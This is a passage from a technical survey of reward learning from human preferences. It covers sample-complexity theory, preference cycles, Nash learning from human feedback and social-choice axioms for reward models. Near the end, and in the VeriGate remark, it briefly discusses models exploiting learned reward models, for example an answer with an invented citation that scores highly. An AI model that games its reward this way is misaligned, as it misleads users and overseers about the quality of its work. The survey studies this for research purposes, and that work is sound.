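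Changing the discount factor can cause as much trouble as changing the dynamics, because $\gamma$ appears in the shaping formula. Suppose a room is worth nothing, and its reward is shaped using $\gamma=0.99$ and a potential of 1,000 inside the room and 0 outside. Entering the room now gives a reward of 990, and each further step inside gives −10. At $\gamma=0.99$, the later rewards have a discounted total of −990, so the room is still worth 0. With the same rewards but $\gamma=0.98$, they total only −490, so entering the room is worth 500. At $\gamma=0.995$, it is worth −1,000. A researcher who infers a reward from a person's choices, but assumes a slightly different discount factor from the person's, can't rule out errors like this.

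Evidence from more than one environment can narrow the range of possible objectives. If an observer knows only the average payment from two doors when both are equally likely, infinitely many pairs of payments fit. Also knowing the average at 60–40 odds gives two equations in two unknowns, which have a single solution. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments because most sources of evidence from a single environment leave similar ambiguities about the objective.

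## Is learning from preferences harder than learning from rewards?

A learner can find the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons from a judge who makes mistakes at a known rate. In practice comparisons are limited, so it matters how many the learner needs. Comparisons differ from rewards in three ways that people often conflate: a comparison is relative, it usually covers a whole trajectory rather than a single step, and it comes from a person, whose time costs money.

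Each difference can occur without the others. An exam mark gives absolute feedback on a whole paper, and a chess annotator who compares two moves gives relative feedback on a single step. A program can compare two trajectories using almost no computation.

### Two opposite answers

In 2020 Xu and colleagues called learning from preferences "much harder" than learning from rewards, for two reasons. First, the judge responds to the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, so the learner gets no information about individual steps. Second, comparisons don't determine the constant in the reward, so the learner can't estimate the entries of a Q-table. They concluded that methods such as Q-learning and value iteration generally don't apply.

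Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They put an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the judge. The algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory, as it normally would, and the interface produces an answer as follows:

1. Before learning starts, run a random policy once and keep the result as a reference trajectory.
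2. Keep track of all the candidate reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far.
3. When the algorithm asks about a new trajectory, check whether the candidates roughly agree on how much better or worse it is than the reference. If they do, return that difference without asking the judge.
4. If they don't, ask the judge to compare the trajectory with the reference many times. Convert the share of wins into a difference in reward, return it, and discard the candidates that fit it badly.

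Suppose walk A in the corridor, with a return of −18, is the reference. The judge prefers the direct walk to it about 95% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry model converts into a return difference of 3. The judge prefers walk B only 0.25% of the time, for a difference of −6. The algorithm therefore receives 3 for the direct walk and −6 for walk B, instead of −15 and −24. Both numbers are 18 too high, but this is harmless because the 18 is added once to every trajectory. If the judge compared single moves with a reference move, the error would apply at every step but would still be harmless in Wang and colleagues' setting, where all episodes have the same length.

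### What the interface costs

The algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with the true rewards, as long as it can tolerate small errors in them. The number of comparisons is at most about

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2},$$

where $d$ measures how varied the possible reward functions are and $g$ is the error the algorithm tolerates. The link function is the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice, and $\alpha$ is its smallest slope.

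Asking the judge about every trajectory would make the human workload grow with the amount of experience. Learning the whole reward function beforehand would require exploring the environment first, which can be as hard as the original problem. The interface avoids both, but the comparisons can still outnumber the episodes. For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, where the judge compares single steps, Wang and colleagues show that $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a slope $\alpha$ of 0.2, the second bound is 500 times the first. Both are only upper limits. For trajectory comparisons, the paper also gives a modified algorithm whose bound depends on $d$ rather than $d^3$.

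The slope is the larger problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it falls quickly as the difference in return grows:

| Largest difference in return | How often the better trajectory wins | Slope $\alpha$ | $1/\alpha^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 490 million |

Suppose two trajectories are better than the reference by 10 and by 11. They win 99.995% and 99.998% of their comparisons with it, so finding out which is better would take an enormous number of these comparisons. When the two are compared directly with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time. A reference from a random policy therefore becomes less useful as the learner improves.

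Wang and colleagues conjectured that a more local measure of the slope could replace the worst-case slope. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes have since proved such a result for single-step problems in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026). Their algorithm chooses both options in each comparison, favouring pairs that look good and whose difference is still uncertain. Earlier bounds typically contained the factor $1/\alpha$, which exceeds 22,000 when rewards can differ by 10. In the new bound, that factor affects only a lower-order term, and the main term depends on the slope at the best option, where the curve is steep. They conclude that preferences are as statistically efficient as rewards in this setting.

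### Assumptions that the reduction can't do without

The interface has to know the link function. Wang and colleagues prove this with three outcomes. Judges prefer the first to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80% of the time, and the first to the third 90.3% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these figures. So does another link, in which the probability rises in a straight line for differences up to 0.3 and about half as steeply after that. The agent can have the second outcome for certain, or take a gamble with a 61% chance of the first and a 39% chance of the third:

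| Link | Reward of first | Of second | Of third | Average of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.02 | Second outcome |
| The other link | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 | Gamble |

(The paper prints the gamble's two probabilities the wrong way round, which would make the second outcome better under both links.) No number of comparisons between outcomes can show which row is right. But the two links disagree only when the chance of the first outcome is between 60% and about 62%, so a slightly wrong link may often do little harm.

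The slope must also stay above zero. Wang and colleagues prove this with a judge who never makes a mistake. Such a judge's answers reveal only how the outcomes rank, and as in the gamble described earlier, a ranking isn't always enough to determine whether a risk is worth taking.

Xu and colleagues found a related problem that arises even when judges make no errors. Suppose one policy earns 1 in 10% of trials and 0 in the rest, while another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the expected return but loses 90% of the comparisons. They extend the argument to show that, among three policies, the first can usually beat the second, the second the third, and the third the first. Their method therefore assumes that the policy with the higher expected return wins more than half of the comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in expected return.

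That assumption removes the need to know the link, but it can be false even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. In the example with three outcomes, the gamble beats the second outcome with probability $0.61\times0.7+0.39\times0.2=0.505$, so the gamble is better under Xu and colleagues' assumption but slightly worse under the Bradley–Terry rewards.

### How far the two claims conflict

The numbers in the two papers differ less than their conclusions suggest. Xu and colleagues' method works backwards from the last step and runs a tournament between the actions in each state. One version needs about $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. They note that this was also the best known bound on the number of episodes needed to learn from rewards. By "much harder" they mainly mean that the standard algorithms don't apply. The reference trajectory resolves their objection about the unknown constant.

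It does not answer their objection about sums. If the judge compares trajectories, the interface returns one number per trajectory, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm must be able to learn from that. An algorithm that needs a reward at every step requires a judge who can compare single steps, which would be difficult if the steps were, say, the individual motor commands of a walking robot. The remaining question is how much harder it is to learn from one number at the end of a trajectory than from a reward at every step.

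### The price of waiting until the end

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that receive only the total reward of each episode, as a number. Their algorithm looks for a reward function that explains the totals and a value function that satisfies the Bellman equation for that reward. Among the pairs that fit the data well, it favours those that promise a high return, so it keeps exploring. It needs at most about

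$$\frac{C\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $d$ is the complexity of the functions it considers and $C$ is small if one set of data can cover the states and actions that all the policies would visit. This is within about a factor of $H$ of the bound for a comparable algorithm with rewards at every step. Replacing the totals with Bradley–Terry comparisons leaves the bound the same, apart from logarithms and a constant that depends on how noisy the judge is.

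The algorithm has to choose the two functions together. If it first fits a reward and then explores as though that reward were correct, it can get stuck and, in the worst case, never collect the data that would reveal the error, no matter how many episodes it runs.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that a learner with a fixed set of recorded trajectories needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ of them if it sees only one number per trajectory. This is a factor of $H$, the number of steps, more than it needs with rewards at every step. In a 20-step task, that is roughly 20 times as much data. No algorithm can avoid the extra factor in general, even if the environment is deterministic and offers only two actions. Learning from comparisons has the same leading rate as learning from one number per trajectory.

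Chen and colleagues also construct tasks with only two steps and known dynamics, in which the reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. They prove that about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough if the learner sees the reward at each step, but that the number needed grows exponentially with $d$ if it sees only the total reward.

A simple example shows how a total can leave out so much information. Suppose each action is a direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, and $x$ measures how closely it points towards an unknown target, from −1 to 1. The first step gives a reward of $x$, and the second gives the larger of $0.5-x$ and 0. The learner can see from the first reward how close it is. But the total is 0.5 for every action with $x$ below 0.5, so a learner that sees only the total can't tell whether it is getting closer until $x$ exceeds 0.5. A third of all directions are that close in two dimensions,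 but only about one in 20 million are in 100 dimensions.

This doesn't contradict the upper bound, because $C$ can be huge when the agent has so many different actions. The factor of $H$ applies when the data can cover the relevant actions, and the exponential increase arises when they can't and the learner has to rely on the reward's structure.

Totals are also much easier to learn from than some other outcomes. Ren and Xie consider a task that succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the outcome is the product of the step results instead of their sum. Any learner that works from recorded outcomes may then need about $2^H$ trajectories, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 20 steps with two options each, that is about a million.

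### A number or a yes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, separate the length of what the judge sees from the amount of information in the answer. They divide an episode into equal segments, and the learner receives either a noisy total for each segment or a yes-or-no answer whose probability depends on the total. They measure regret, the reward lost during learning compared with always following the best policy. For a 20-step episode with step rewards between −1 and 1, their bounds imply these relative levels of regret, leaving out constants and logarithms:

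| Segments per episode | Steps in each | With totals | With yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.5 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.5 | 210 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 24 |
| 20 | 1 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

When the feedback is a numerical total, using shorter segments makes almost no difference. Long segments do make learning extremely hard when the feedback is a yes-or-no answer, and Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. This happens because the link function is nearly flat at high totals, so totals of 15 and 16 both produce a "yes" nearly every time and are hard to tell apart.

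These yes-or-no answers are absolute, so the difficulty comes from compressing a long total into one bit, not from relative feedback. Comparisons may even have an advantage, because a learner can choose to compare two good trajectories, where the judge's answer is informative, but can't move the threshold for a "yes". Ben Yahmed and colleagues' result supports this for single-step problems. For longer tasks, *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) proves that one comparison per round between two complete trajectories is enough for the learned policy's value to approach the best possible, under broad conditions on the rewards and dynamics.

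Most of this theory still relies on a known link function. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows for imperfect judges, but it too assumes that the learner knows the link function and has a fixed reference policy.

### Judges with realistic errors

Testing algorithms with real people is slow, so researchers often use a program that knows the true reward and answers as a judge would. Early tests mostly used a program that never made mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a benchmark with six simulated judges:

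| Judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher return |
| Stoc | Follows the Bradley–Terry model |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip is good enough |
| Equal | Calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |

The experiments tested two algorithms on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each, and measured performance relative to training on the true reward. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal judges, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, so a judge who admits that a pair is too close to call can be better than one who always picks a winner.

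The algorithms did poorly with Stoc even though they assume exactly that kind of judge. In theory, they are guaranteed to succeed with enough comparisons, but these experiments apparently used too few to average out the noise.

A learner can learn more from a limited number of comparisons by choosing which ones to ask about. On the four-legged robot, asking about the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain worked better than asking about random pairs, even though more of the uncertain pairs turned out to be ties. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) presents a method that selects informative comparisons in batches, so that several people can answer in parallel. In experiments, the method was competitive with learning from rewards and needed only a small number of comparisons.

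### The same data with and without rewards

In *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024) measured more directly what is lost by learning from comparisons instead of rewards. They used nine sets of recorded movements by simulated robots. For each set, they generated a million Bradley–Terry comparisons between 20-step clips and fitted a reward to the comparisons. They then trained the same algorithm on the true rewards and on the fitted ones.

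| Training | Total score over nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Copying the recorded behaviour | 439.0 |
| Fitted reward, same algorithm as with true rewards | 587.4 |
| Fitted reward, only actions close to the recorded ones | 669.6 |
| True rewards | 730.5 |

The same algorithm scored 80% as high when trained on the fitted reward as when trained on the true rewards. Two of the nine datasets accounted for more than 60% of the shortfall. A method that kept the robot's actions close to the recorded ones reached 92%, but it could also practise in the simulator, whereas the algorithm trained on true rewards used only the recordings. All the scores are for the best policy found during training, which someone without access to the true reward couldn't identify.

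The researchers also fitted one reward model to the true rewards and another to the comparisons, then used the same algorithm to train policies on each. They scored each policy with the model it was trained on, so that model's errors didn't lower the score. Training on the model fitted to comparisons still often took much longer to produce a good policy, and sometimes never did. A reward model fitted to comparisons can therefore be harder to optimise as well as less accurate.

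### When step-by-step scores are worse

If the step rewards are correct, feedback at every step is at least as good as feedback at the end, because the learner can add up the rewards. But for language models that solve problems in many steps, *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a program can often check the final answer reliably, while the scores for intermediate steps come from a learned model that can be biased and that the language model can learn to exploit.

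*SeekJudge* (2026) compared two reward schemes for agents that operate a computer through its screen. One version received a single reward for the whole trajectory, and the other also received a score for each step. For one agent, adding the step scores lowered the success rate on new tasks from 16.2% to 14.5% in Chrome and from 28.9% to 18.9% in operating-system tasks, but raised it from 38.8% to 40.3% in presentation software.

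## What can be optimised when preferences fit no reward?

The methods described so far assume that some reward explains the judges' choices, even if it is hard to find. A small example breaks that assumption. Suppose a language model can give three answers to a question, A, B and C. Judges prefer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of two thirds means a difference in reward of $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so the rewards would have to satisfy

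$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=3\ln2\approx2.08.$$

The left-hand side is zero whatever the rewards are. Changing the link function wouldn't help, because any reward that matched the judges' preferences would have to satisfy $r_A>r_B>r_C>r_A$.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

None of the judges has to be confused. Suppose they fall into three groups of equal size, each with a perfectly orderly ranking:

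| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in the 1780s.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no pair of answers is exactly tied, some reward ranks every pair as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Checking every group of three answers is enough to detect a cycle, because any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. Suppose a longer cycle starts with A beating B and B beating C. If C beats A, these three answers form a cycle. Otherwise A beats C, so dropping B leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually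 gives a cycle of three.

Cycles become likely when there are many answers. If three people rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 300 answers, it is at least 99.7%. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of judges of three or more, the chance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows, even if some answers tend to be more popular than others.

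Real judges don't rank at random, and cycles should be much rarer on questions where they mostly agree. A cycle among poor answers also does little harm if another answer beats all of them.

### What a reward model learns from a cycle

In the even cycle, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison, while predicting the true win rates would give 0.637. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits this excess of 0.057 into an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The embedding loss comes from answers that the reward model cannot distinguish, and the agreement cost from preferences that no reward can fit, however much information the model has about the answers.

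Suppose the model's input is a single feature of each answer, and A and C have the same value of it. The model then averages A's win rate of two thirds against B with C's win rate of one third against B, and gets one half. The cycle disappears because the model can't distinguish A from C, and the whole 0.057 is embedding loss. Adding a second feature that distinguishes them removes the embedding loss but restores the cycle, so the whole 0.057 becomes agreement cost.

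Dong and colleagues proved lower bounds on the two parts that move in opposite directions as the representation becomes richer. They also tested reward models on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot conversations, and the total excess was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The rise beyond that number presumably comes from how the rewards were fitted. Cycles alone can't explain it, because a flexible reward model can always leave an extra feature unused, so adding one can't raise the lowest achievable loss.

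If the cycle is uneven, the fitted rewards are no longer equal. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for each answer, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate. At the lowest loss, each answer's predicted average win rate equals the observed one, since otherwise a small change in its reward would reduce the loss. The predicted average rises with the reward, so answers with higher average win rates have higher rewards. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda rule.

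Suppose 90% of judges prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The average win rates are 65% for A, 50% for C and 35% for B. A policy that maximises the fitted reward always answers A, although 60% of judges prefer C to A.

The fitted reward can also rank answers against the majority's preference when there is no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two judges rank the answers A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, but the fitted reward ranks A first because A has the higher average win rate, 70% against 60%, as all five judges prefer it to B. It is debatable whether ranking A first is a mistake, since every judge ranks A first or second, while two of the five rank C last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda rule favours widely acceptable answers, and critics object that it rewards blandness.

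The effect of near-duplicates is harder to defend. Add a reworded copy of B to the even cycle, and suppose judges are indifferent between B and the copy. The average win rates become 56% for A, 50% for B and its copy, and 44% for C. A now has the highest reward only because the answer it beats appears twice. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so how often each answer is sampled can affect which one gets the highest reward.

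### A policy that no other policy beats

Another objective uses the win rates directly. Let $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the probability that a judge prefers an answer from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. The aim is to find

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The policy $\pi^*$ has the best possible result against its toughest opponent. In a game where two players each choose a policy, both choosing $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by switching. The game is symmetric, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against any opponent. Such a policy exists if there are finitely many answers.

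For the even cycle, let $p$, $q$ and $s$ be the probabilities of A, B and C. Against an opponent who always answers A, the policy gains when it answers C and loses equally much when it answers B, so it needs $s\ge q$. Opponents who always answer B or C require $p\ge s$ and $q\ge p$. Together, these conditions give

$$p\ge s\ge q\ge p,$$

so each answer has a probability of one third.

In an uneven cycle of three answers, each answer's probability is proportional to how far the win rate between the other two is from 50%. In the 90–60–60 cycle, C therefore gets a weight of 40, and A and B get 10 each.

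| Preferences | Highest fitted reward | Equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|
| Even cycle | All equal | One third each |
| Cycle with win rates of 90%, 60% and 60% | A | A 1/6, B 1/6, C 2/3 |
| Even cycle plus a copy of B | A | A 1/3, C 1/3, B and its copy 1/3 between them |
| Five judges, two for A, B, C and three for C, A, B | A | C |
| Even cycle plus an answer D that beats each of the others 51% of the time | D | D |

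Voting theorists call the equilibrium the maximal lottery and have known of it since 1965. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends it for aligning language models.

### Learning the equilibrium

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turned this objective into a training method. The method first trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates how often people prefer the first. With enough data and a flexible enough model, these estimates don't depend on which answers the training data paired most often, whereas a fitted reward does.

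The policy then writes one answer, an opponent writes another, and the policy's reward is the estimated win rate minus one half. As in standard RLHF, a penalty of strength $\tau$ keeps the policy near a reference policy. With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

If the opponent is always the last policy and each new policy is the best response to it, the policies never settle in the even cycle, because the best response to A is C, to C is B, and to B is A again. More gradual forms of self-play can also circle around the equilibrium. The average of all the past policies may still converge, but storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of memory.

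The opponent in Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that the latest policy then converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. After $T$ updates its KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most

$$\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

Under this bound, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 800 updates at $\tau=1$ and 80,000 at $\tau=0.1$. A weaker penalty brings the target closer to people's preferences but requires more updates for the same guarantee.

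Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarisation, with a large language model as the judge. A version of Nash-MD that put a small weight on the reference policy beat ordinary RLHF in 60% of comparisons and plain self-play in 59%. A policy trained only against the reference model lost to RLHF in 85%. The researchers warn against treating these results as a comparison of Nash learning with RLHF, because Nash learning used a preference model and RLHF used a reward model, and the two models may have differed in quality.

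Later work has concentrated on convergence:

- *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a simple form of self-play is equivalent to IPO applied to answers generated during training. It proves that the method converges, but finds a possible instability and proposes a stabilised version.
- Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove fast convergence to the equilibrium of the original game, without a penalty, if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. This is a demanding condition for a language model, whose possible answers include gibberish.
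- Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that the cost of standard iterative methods can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens, because the policy doesn't explore enough. Their method adds deliberate exploration and removes the exponential growth.

The same objective works for tasks with many steps. Wang and colleagues turn preferences between trajectories into a game between two reinforcement learners. If the preferences depend only on each trajectory's final state, the two can learn independently, using existing algorithms for rewards that an adversary may change. Preferences that depend on the whole trajectory require a more specialised algorithm.

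### What the equilibrium gives up

When no answer beats all the others, the equilibrium policy has to randomise, so a person who asks the same question twice may get conflicting advice. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes this and proposes a game in which the players move one after the other instead of simultaneously.

Liu and colleagues see the randomness as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences. They prove that the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when that answer beats every other, and that under their models of random rankings such an answer becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. RLHF without a penalty tends to settle on one answer even when preferences form a cycle. But the equilibrium also ignores minority preferences when one answer beats every other. In the last row of the table, D receives all the probability although 49% of judges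 prefer A to D and 49% prefer B to D. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no smooth change to the game's payoffs can make the policy match people's preferences exactly.

The equilibrium also depends on which answers are available. It gives A, B and C a probability of one third each when they are the only answers, and zero when D is added. A language model has no fixed list of answers, so the equilibrium depends on what the competing policies can write.

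The preference model can also cause problems. It estimates the probability that the first of two answers is preferred. If the answers are then swapped, the two estimates should add up to 100%, but they won't if the model favours whichever answer it sees first. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* finds that several models in current use don't guarantee this symmetry, which its results on majority preferences require.

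Win rates also give little information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose 60% of people value A at 0.3 and B at 0, while the rest value B at 1 and A at 0. If their choices follow a Bradley–Terry model that multiplies differences in value by $\beta=10$, A wins 57% of comparisons. Both RLHF and Nash learning then favour A, even though its average value is 0.18 and B's is 0.40.

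In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the trained policy's average value. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below $\beta/2$, or 5 in this example. Nash learning achieves that limit, even when the policy must stay near a reference policy. Under the same restriction, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with $\beta$. This is a stronger argument for the equilibrium than cycles are, because it also applies when majority preferences contain no cycles. But the result is for the worst-case population, and the typical gap may be much smaller.

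### A complete ordering with no optimal policy

Ruling out cyclic preferences doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) assumes only an ordering of lotteries over trajectories. It defines a policy as optimal if no other policy does better from any history that can occur.

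Their counterexample takes two steps. At each step an agent presses button 0 or button 1, and a light then shows red or green with equal probability. The ordering has two rules:

- If the first press was certainly 0 and the light that followed was certainly red, more presses of button 1 are better.
- In every other case, fewer presses of button 1 are better.

The ordering is complete and transitive because it ranks each lottery by a single number, the expected number of presses with a plus or minus sign. At the start, nobody can be certain that the light will turn red, so the second rule applies and the best plan never presses button 1. But if the agent presses button 0 and the light turns red, the first rule applies and the agent should press button 1. The example therefore has a best plan from the start, but no policy that remains best as events unfold.

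Consistency prevents this. It requires that if lottery B is at least as good as lottery A, then mixing each with the same lottery C, in the same proportion, leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. The button example violates this condition because pressing 1 after a certain red light is better than pressing 0, but mixing both options with one from another branch brings in the second rule and reverses the order.

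Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists if a complete, transitive ordering is also consistent and the task has finitely many steps, observations and actions. One can find such a policy by working backwards, as in dynamic programming, and choosing at each possible history the action that leads to the best lottery, given the choices already made for later steps. Consistency guarantees that improving one branch never makes the whole plan worse.

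Consistency is weaker than the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The theorem also doesn't require continuity, so it covers goals that no reward expresses. One is a strict priority, like the autonomous taxi's rule that safety comes first. Another ranks every plan with some risk of disaster below every plan with no such risk, and ranks the risky plans only by the size of the risk. Two safe plans of different quality then become equally bad when mixed in the same proportion with the same risky plan, which violates independence but not consistency. However, the policy may have to depend on the whole history, which requires memory.

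If judges can't compare some behaviours, there may be no single best policy. Drago and colleagues instead aim to recover a set of undominated policies, from which someone must still choose. Each of these policies can be improved on one objective only by doing worse on another.

### Reward fitting as a voting rule

Fitting one reward to many people's judgements is a way of counting votes, so one can test it against the conditions that voting theorists impose on elections. Two have received most attention:

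- **Unanimity**, also called Pareto optimality. If every judge prefers one answer to another, it should have the higher reward.
- **Majority consistency.** If the majority preferences contain no cycle, the rewards should rank every pair as the majority does.

With a separate reward for each answer and complete comparison data, the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies unanimity when every judge has a consistent ranking, because an answer that everyone prefers to another has a higher average win rate. The fit fails majority consistency, as the example of the five judges showed. Halpern and colleagues describe a simple change that many developers already make, replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting. The answers are then ordered by how many pairwise contests they win. This puts C first for the five judges, but the even cycle is still a three-way tie.

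Actual reward models don't have a separate reward for each answer. They calculate it from features, and then even unanimity can fail. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a minimal example with one judge. The judge's score for an answer is half its first feature plus its second. The fitted reward is also a weighted sum of the two features, but the squares of its weights must add up to 1. With numbers filled in, the result is:

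| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Judge's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The judge prefers R to Q, but the fitted reward ranks Q higher. Almost all the weight goes to the first feature, which separates P clearly from the other two. Ranking Q and R correctly would hardly reduce the loss, because they are close together. With several judges, the weights need no explicit limit. If judges disagree about a pair, a large difference in reward in either direction increases the loss, so the disagreement keeps the weights small.

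The judges in this work can also stand for written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If unanimity fails, an answer can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both conditions can still fail when the reward is more flexible, such as a polynomial of any fixed degree. In their construction, two judges share a ranking and a third reverses it, except for one pair of nearly identical answers on which all three agree. The polynomial that best fits the other answers slopes the wrong way at that pair. Unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, if the size of the weights is suitably limited.

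These theorems first fix the reward's complexity and then construct a set of answers for which unanimity fails. The polynomial construction needs 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For any given set of answers, a flexible enough reward can score each one separately, which restores unanimity for those answers but does not guarantee it for answers that nobody has compared.

Hollender and Kraiczy also try changing the data. If the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of the feature space, a linear reward satisfies unanimity under their assumptions, even for unseen answers, though majority consistency can still fail. Real comparison data won't be this uniform, but a developer could select or reweight comparisons to make it more so.

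*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) keeps the linear reward and measures how much correction it needs. Suppose three answers have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse, so it cannot put the middle answer first. Adding 1.001 to the middle answer's reward puts it first. Nasipuri and colleagues use a linear program to find the smallest total of such corrections that satisfies both conditions. If the majority preferences contain cycles, they drop enough majority verdicts to break the cycles, but never a unanimous one.

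The corrections apply only to answers in the dataset, so a new answer is scored by the linear part alone. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of human judgements about deliberation, the linear reward from this version violated the two kinds of preference 16% less often than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

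## What happens when a learned reward stands in for the goal?

When a control engineer writes down the cost $x^2+u^2$, the formula defines the designer's objective. It may be a bad choice, but it can't be inaccurate, and it applies to a deviation of 1,000 as much as to a deviation of 1. A reward model is an estimate of someone else's judgement, fitted to comparisons between particular behaviours, and its scores are reliable only for behaviour that resembles them. Training a policy on those scores moves its behaviour away from the data, towards whatever the model rates most highly. If the model rates some behaviour highly by mistake, training will tend to produce that behaviour.

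### Picking the best of n answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is to sample $n$ answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of the answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The winning answer is then partly good and partly lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for averages of zero is

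$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score}\times\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of error}}.$$

Here the two variances are equal, so on average half of the winner's score reflects its quality. The highest-scoring of 10 answers has an average score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09.

With errors like these, adding candidates always raises quality, but by less than it raises the score. Quality falls only if some errors are much larger than the rest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 uses a trick, such as an invented but impressive citation, and the reward model scores that answer at 10 although its quality is −2.

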